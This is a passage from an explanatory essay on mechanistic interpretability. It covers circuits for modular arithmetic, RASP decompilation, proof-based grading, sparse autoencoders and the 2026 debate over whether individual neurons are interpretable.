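A smaller case, 3 + 5 modulo 7, which equals 1, is easy to check by hand. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1. The table shows the scores from step 3 at three frequencies and their sum.

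| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1.00 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a small error could produce the wrong answer. With three frequencies, the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere, and the lead grows to 3.50.

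*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the idea behind the formulas is simple: each number is a rotation, and adding two numbers means performing one rotation after the other.

### How closely the formula fits the network

Nanda and colleagues checked the account at several places inside the network. Only six frequencies had a significant size in the table that converts numbers into activations, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations along these directions. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

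They then intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made performance clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Deleting those ten directions and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing among 113 answers (about 4.73).

The description also let Nanda and colleagues trace how the mechanism formed during training, which the network's answers did not reveal. They measured how well the network would do at each stage if it had only the five frequencies. The circular mechanism took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as a training rule that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers. A formula that only matched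 the finished network's outputs would have given researchers no reason to look for this sequence.

Whether this counts as a full translation depends on how strict the standard is. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression at one frequency explains more than 85% of each neuron's variation. The other 79 fit less well, and even the 433 only approximate products of sines and cosines. The intervention results suggest that the leftover activity is mostly noise, because the network does better without it. The formula therefore describes a slightly less noisy network than the real one. It explains how the network reaches correct answers, but is less useful for predicting exactly how confident the network will be in each answer.

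Smolensky expected a similar relation between symbolic rules and units, but researchers can now measure the error. The recovered variables are angles, which vary continuously, unlike the symbols in a payroll program.

### Another way to add, and many networks that do neither

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They called this new algorithm the Pizza and the one described earlier the Clock.

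The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes their midpoint. In the modulo 7 example at frequency 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, at a distance of 0.62 from the centre. The other pairs that add up to 1 include 4 + 4, whose midpoint is 4 itself, and 0 + 1, whose midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. All these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint.

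The two ends of a line have to count as the same, and taking an absolute value achieves this because it ignores a number's sign. Ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily. The difference network for the hall light did so, since max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) is the absolute value of a − b. The Clock instead has to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes easier.

The two algorithms also score the correct answer differently. The Clock's score does not depend on how far apart the two inputs are. The Pizza's score is multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so at frequency 1 the correct answer gets 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle score low because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza's pattern in a network whose attention they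 had held constant, but not in an ordinary transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

For single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it was the wrong algorithm. A case where the two algorithms gave different predictions exposed the error.

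Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different widths and different amounts of attention. Networks with more attention tended to use the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Some networks may use both, with the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. But only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. These percentages come from a deliberately varied sample, so they are not the odds for a standard transformer. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later, so many networks that had solved one of the simplest tasks in the field had no known algorithm.

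Circular methods do appear in different settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that took numbers as pictures and produced a picture of the answer. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports similar wave patterns in a transformer that adds four numbers, but cautions that it is still difficult to fully understand how transformers do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for a single algorithm behind the variants, notes that simple one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer.

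### Revising the account of multiplication

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), multiplication modulo a prime number seemed for a while to need a messier algorithm than addition because researchers had analyzed it with the wrong waves. They had broken down the activations of networks that learned multiplication into the waves that suit addition, and found every frequency instead of the few they had found for addition.

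The right variables are exponents. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore 3 raised to some exponent, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For 2 and 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* rearranges the numbers by exponent, the activations again contain only a few frequencies, and they show that the network adds exponents on a circle. Researchers had missed this short description because they were using the wrong variables, so failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence that there isn't one.

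Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Another example is the 120 ways of reordering five cards. The result of combining two reorderings can depend on which comes first. For example, swapping the first two cards and then reversing the pack gives a different result from reversing it first. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the result of combining two operations from a group, and proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group.

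Their algorithm uses a standard mathematical tool called a representation, which assigns a grid of numbers (a matrix) to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing the operations in turn. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal to get a score. If c is correct, the matrices cancel and the score is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

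In the network trained on five cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One is a single number recording whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Using only the predicted scores reduced the loss by 70%. Networks trained from different random starting points differed in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general method recurs across networks but the specific circuits do not.

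Other researchers interpreted similar networks differently. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five and six items. They concluded that the networks sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move the first item to the same position. In 2024 Wu and colleagues described further structure in these networks and took a step towards unifying the two accounts.

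The two accounts are hard to tell apart partly because they overlap mathematically. The matrices with four rows and columns already encode where each card goes, so finding them in a network does not show whether it multiplies matrices or sorts reorderings into classes. To decide, researchers have to examine how the network's next step uses the numbers in those matrices. Choosing between rival descriptions of one network is also a problem well beyond groups.

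### Writing programs for transformers

All these accounts took a great deal of human work, which Nanda and colleagues name as an obstacle to studying larger models. Automating that work requires a language for writing down the algorithm. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

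A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions. A "select" operation sets which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation collects the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. To reverse the word "cab", a program makes position 0 select position 2, position 1 select itself and position 2 select position 0. Aggregating the letters then gives "bac".

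A transformer may be able to run one program for a task but learn a different one in training. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the patterns matched only partially for reversing a string.

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer by writing the program's selections into attention weights and its other functions into lookup tables. Researchers can test interpretability methods on such a transformer because they already know the correct explanation. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains another model to recover the RASP program from a transformer's weights, using pairs of programs and weights produced by compiling randomly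 generated programs.

Compiled transformers, however, are unusually easy to read. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attention is "hard", meaning each position attends only to its selected positions, and that they often have more layers than they need. Training usually produces softer attention. A method that works on compiled weights may therefore fail on trained ones. One response is to constrain training so that the result is always readable. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the "Transformer Programs" of Friedman and colleagues (2023), which are transformers restricted so that they can be converted directly into code after training. This helps someone who wants a readable model, but it does not tell us what an ordinary network has learned.

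### Recovering programs from trained networks

In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues tried to translate ordinary trained networks into programs, though they used recurrent networks instead of transformers. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, tries to convert the hidden state into whole numbers or bits, tabulates how they change, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers column by column only has to store whether to carry a 1. If MIPS can find that bit in the hidden state, it has only a few cases to tabulate. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a language model current at the time, solved 30 by writing programs itself, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

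Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, applied the idea to small transformers trained in the normal way. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales each list of activations according to its own spread. But the program can be enormous, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a string.

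They then simplify the program by removing lines and checking whether its outputs still match the network's. Where possible, they replace learned tables with simple operations from a library, such as "select the position with the same token". They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's answer at every scored position for at least 90% of random inputs. Three lines are enough for the task of finding the most frequent letter. The program counts how often each letter occurs, uses the counts as scores, and picks the letter with the highest score.

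Another program copies a list that has no repeated items. It labels each position with the item before it, then looks for the position whose label matches the item it has just written. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and it has just written 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and writes the item there, which is 6. Researchers had already described this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here an automatic procedure recovered it as code.

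Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that performed best on the longer inputs. Their success in translating a model into an algorithm depended heavily on whether it performed well on those inputs.

| Kind of task | Coped with longer inputs | Programs recovered | Did not cope | Programs recovered |
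|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method therefore found programs for 17 of the 28 tasks, and for 17 of the 22 on which a network handled longer inputs. The programs were also fairly stable. Ten networks trained from different random starting points to find the most frequent letter yielded seven circuit diagrams but only one program. This suggests that a program can capture what networks have in common even when their wiring differs. But the 90% threshold is lenient for a claim of translation, since a program can pass while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten.

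Huang and colleagues think the method fails on networks that do poorly on longer inputs because those networks are collections of shortcuts that have no short program. They tested this on six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, looking for a program that only had to match the short inputs. The method found one for three of the networks but still failed for the other three, so a network can perform a simple task almost perfectly without having a program that this method can find.

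The failures may instead mean that the method is too limited. It failed on five formal languages for which the network handled longer inputs, and in those cases the problem was layer normalization. The history of modular multiplication is also a reason not to conclude too quickly that a network has no short description. Nobody yet knows how many of the failures are due to the network and how many to the method.

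### Using proofs to grade explanations

The tests so far rely on samples, percentages of variation and chosen thresholds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test, which measures how much an explanation helps someone prove that a network is accurate.

Running a small network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. An explanation of the network can shorten the proof by showing that the network processes many inputs in the same way.

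Modular addition shows how this would work. If a network followed the Clock exactly, its scores would depend only on a+b−c, so a proof for addition modulo 113 would have to check only 113 scores instead of one for each of the 1,442,897 combinations of a, b and c. Real scores deviate from the formula, so the proof also needs a limit on the deviation. If no score is off by more than e, the network is certain to be right when the correct answer leads every other answer by more than 2e in the formula. In the modulo 7 example, the lead with three frequencies is 3.50, so the proof works if each score is off by less than 1.75. With one frequency, the lead is only 0.38, and the limit falls to 0.19.

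The hard part is establishing e without checking every input. If the explanation is poor, the proof must either check the unexplained parts case by case, which makes the proof long, or assume the worst case for them, which weakens the guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was the small, patternless errors in the weights. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction, and these allowances accumulate with each step.

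Wu and colleagues used this test on the networks that combine reorderings of five cards. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. The proof is better evidence for their explanation than a good fit would be, because it would fail if the explanation were wrong about an important step. But more than half of the networks have no such guarantee, even though the task has only 14,400 inputs.

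### Why these cases are easier than language models

The networks in all these studies perform small tasks whose mathematics people already understood. Nanda and colleagues could recognize sines and cosines because mathematicians have long used them to study modular arithmetic, and Chughtai and colleagues could look for matrices from textbooks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows how important this knowledge is, since the pattern was invisible until someone chose the right mathematics. No comparable theory specifies which variables a network needs to continue a legal contract or a joke.

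Researchers also chose these tasks because a few lines of code can sort a list or count brackets, so a short description of the network was at least possible. Much of what a language model learns can't be reduced to a short program. For example, no formula generates the capitals of the world's countries, so a program has to store them one by one.

Researchers could also check their accounts much more thoroughly than an account of a language model. Nanda and colleagues had all 12,769 input pairs, and each network did one job. A language model does many jobs with the same weights, and nobody can list its possible inputs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that complexity is the main obstacle to such a theory, and that the data themselves have "defied simple characterization". If so, a network trained on those data probably has no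 simple description as a whole.

Huang and colleagues similarly doubt that an entire language model could be written as a simple RASP program, given the variety of its training data, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. The induction head is one reason to take that possibility seriously, since essentially the same mechanism appears in their copying program and in real language models. Researchers have also looked for circular methods of addition inside language models. To find any such program in a large model, they first have to identify its variables among activations that are also used in thousands of other tasks.

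## Do neurons carry the meanings, or do directions across many neurons?

A symbolic redescription needs a vocabulary, and a network's individual neurons are the obvious first candidates. If each neuron stood for one thing, researchers could name the neurons and write rules using those names. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried this on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons had plain descriptions, such as "curve" or "dog's head", but neuron 4e:55 responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

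A neuron that responds to several things that seem unrelated is polysemantic. Like the unit shared by dog and car in the four-unit code, such a neuron is awkward to use in a written rule. Researchers met so many neurons like this, especially in language models, that much of the field stopped treating neurons as the units of meaning. They looked for features in directions instead. A direction is a fixed proportion of activity across neurons, so activations of 2 and 4 lie in the same direction as activations of 1 and 2, only twice as far out. (Some features may follow curves instead, as the numbers in the modular addition network did.)

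### Storing three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how superposition could let a network store more features than it has neurons. The features' directions have to overlap. A very small case has three features and two neurons, whose activations can be negative. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

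feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets a negative result to zero.

| Active features | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After cutting negative values |
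|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers both, but each at half strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

The code therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Suppose each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always read feature 3 as zero would make a squared error of 1 whenever feature 3 was active, so its average error would be p. The overlapping code makes a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p), and an error of 3 when all three are, which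 happens with probability p³. Its average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the average error is about 0.00015 for the overlapping code and 0.01 for the network with separate neurons. If each is active half the time, the overlapping code is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Most of what a language model might represent, such as a particular bridge or a line of computer code, is absent from most text, so overlapping codes could greatly reduce the number of neurons it needs.

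Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In the example, the first neuron has an activation of −0.5 whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active, so its activation alone is not enough to tell which of the two is active.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one neuron computes "cat plus car" and another computes "cat minus car". Both respond to cats and to cars, yet the two neurons represent only two features, in perpendicular directions, and half the sum of their activations gives back "cat" exactly. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron seems to respond to, and superposition is one hypothesis about the cause, so evidence of polysemanticity does not by itself show superposition.

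### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

In the toy example we chose the directions, but nobody knows in advance which ones a trained network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry: h = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ). The list h is usually much longer than x.
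2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results: x̂ = W_d h + b_d. Each column of W_d is one direction, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries in use. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

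The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. Because the three directions add up to zero, the activations (1, 0) can be written as feature 1 alone or as twice feature 1 plus feature 2 plus feature 3. The strengths total 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, simpler description.

The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. If λ is 0.2 and the strength of feature 1 is h₁, the loss is (1 − h₁)² + 0.2h₁, which is lowest at h₁ = 0.9, although the true value is 1. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths, but they still lose some accuracy by keeping the description short.

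Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made the method prominent in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a dictionary with more than 4,000 entries on a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Many entries responded to one recognizable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The neurons were much harder to interpret. A human rater gave the median neuron 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

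A year later the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model at the time. Mint's *Researchers are figuring out how large language models work* describes this as a step up from the very small models of 2023. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question, which showed that the entry's direction affected behaviour. The dictionary still seemed incomplete, because Claude could list all the boroughs of London but the researchers found entries for only some of them.

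### Weak results against simpler methods

A user can also get a model to talk about a bridge by asking it to, so the Golden Gate experiment did not show that this effect requires a sparse autoencoder. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench, a benchmark for comparing such methods. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text from a model's activations, and whether it can steer the model towards a concept while keeping its answers sensible.

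Simply asking the model worked best for steering. A simple calculation worked well for detection: researchers take the average activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. The result is a direction, and a new text scores highly if its activations point that way. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. In the same year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple trained classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and gave the autoencoders lower priority.

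These results count against sparse autoencoders as tools, but not against the idea that directions carry meanings. The method that beat them at detection also uses a direction. Its advantage is that it uses labels for the concept it detects, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find concepts without labels.

The dictionaries had other problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 commentary, recalls that teams mapping the same model reported different features, so a network may not have one correct dictionary. Features were also vaguer than their labels. One that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any loosely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to religion. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also score well on the usual overall measures, so a high score does not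 prove that the features come from anything the network learned.

### Cammarata's argument that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons for bad reasons. His working hypothesis is that a network's own neurons are mostly legible, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company with a commercial interest in whether he is right.

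He first looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 and noticed that the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it, and it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

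The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because the original description gave no reason to expect it. A description that correctly predicts new cases is better supported than a label that only fits the cases it was invented to cover. To complete the test, a researcher would also have to count the V-shaped objects that don't activate the neuron, because if there are many, "V shape" is too broad.

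Another famous example in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. If he is right, the example lacks something superposition requires, because storing a feature is only useful if the network later retrieves it.

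#### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new things during training, each related to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings. Under recursive generalization, a researcher can find the reason for each step, whereas under superposition a network groups features because they rarely occur at the same time, so the grouping reveals almost nothing about them.

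Poor tools can also make a neuron's responses seem less related than they are. One neuron responds to text about the Titanic and seemed to respond to unrelated text as well. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", but the tool had analyzed only the preceding words. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

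#### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, which he thinks made its later layers overflow. He retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret.

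He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller ones had broader meanings. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should instead have combined more unrelated things in their neurons.

This is his most important evidence, because the two explanations predict different results and a researcher can vary the network's size while keeping the task the same. However, it depends on someone's judgement of which meanings belong together. An image classifier also has far fewer things to represent than a language model, so it may have less need to pack them together.

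### What the audits counted

Cammarata's most widely reported claims are about language models. In 2023, at OpenAI, he started a project that used one language model to describe another's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. His new estimates are far higher.

| Audit | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | About 1.7% interpretable |
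| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons out of 307,200 | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The second result comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which adds that he used modern AI tools. Sampling error is a minor concern, because a random sample of 500 is large enough to estimate a share of 70% to within about four percentage points. How the judges decided that a neuron had "one main meaning" matters much more, since a looser standard than the one from 2023 would raise the share even if nothing else had changed. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They also come from different models.

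The figures for Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, also use a different unit. Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as a separate "pole". Each neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes one sum through a gate that lets positive values through and nearly blocks negative ones, then multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate lets through 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is 6. If the other sum is −2, the activation is −6. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations can therefore mean different things.

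Scoring each pole of a neuron separately is reasonable, but it gives a higher percentage than scoring whole neurons. A neuron whose positive pole means "legal contracts" and whose negative pole means "birds" counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

The results also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. When Cammarata counts only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. He calls the audits preliminary and warns readers against relying on any single score.

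### Replies from Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

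His objection applies well to the "iy" neuron. Knowing how "do it yourself" came to share a neuron with "iy" explains the pairing but does not make them one meaning. A rule that begins "if this neuron is active" remains ambiguous between them. Cammarata thinks researchers should treat such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, because the meanings are similar for the network. That could work for a translation, much as a dictionary lists several senses under one word, but someone would still have to show how later layers distinguish between the senses.

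Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, he suggested that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The same problem arises in the counting network for the hall light. "Counts the switches that are on" and "both switches are on" describe its two neurons correctly, but the descriptions omit that the network subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's. A translation therefore needs the rules that connect the neurons as well as their names.

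MIT Technology Review covered the dispute on 19 October. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the article, Christopher Potts regards the essay as hardly more than a hunch and thinks the problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is compatible with the audits because Cammarata estimated how many neurons have a clear main job, whereas Hilton was describing how much of the whole system anyone understands.

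Cammarata conceded to the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Nanda's second objection therefore remains unanswered. In the essay, Cammarata had already promised a companion paper with more detail on his results for modern language models.

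### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* through Goodfire on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the essay's audit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many MLP layers consist of separate blocks of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

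They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss were 2, this would raise it to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%. The small increase supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, which he had defended in the essay mainly as a matter of judgement.

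Next they traced, in different contexts, which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Having a single or dominant mode is a better criterion than whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron, not on whether a reader can think of a word for the texts. It therefore addresses part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions.

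Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
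- The descriptions allowed a model to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because the description "sports" would separate a passage about tennis from random text even if the neuron responded only to tennis. A vague description is less likely to pass the second test, which requires the right activation strength at each token and checks the effect on the model. In the second test, more than a quarter of the repairable damage remains.

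The paper claims less than the essay's title does. It accepts that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and argues that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can capture.

### Tests by other researchers

Some of the evidence for neurons predates the essay and comes from researchers outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, without the need to train a second network. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. Two of the researchers had also worked on AxBench, where sparse autoencoders scored poorly.

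After the companion paper appeared, a little-known group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a sceptical test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons in each model had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed more active neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

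| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still much higher than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because Goodfire's test left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share for Goodfire's own model was about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with all the neurons ranked together.

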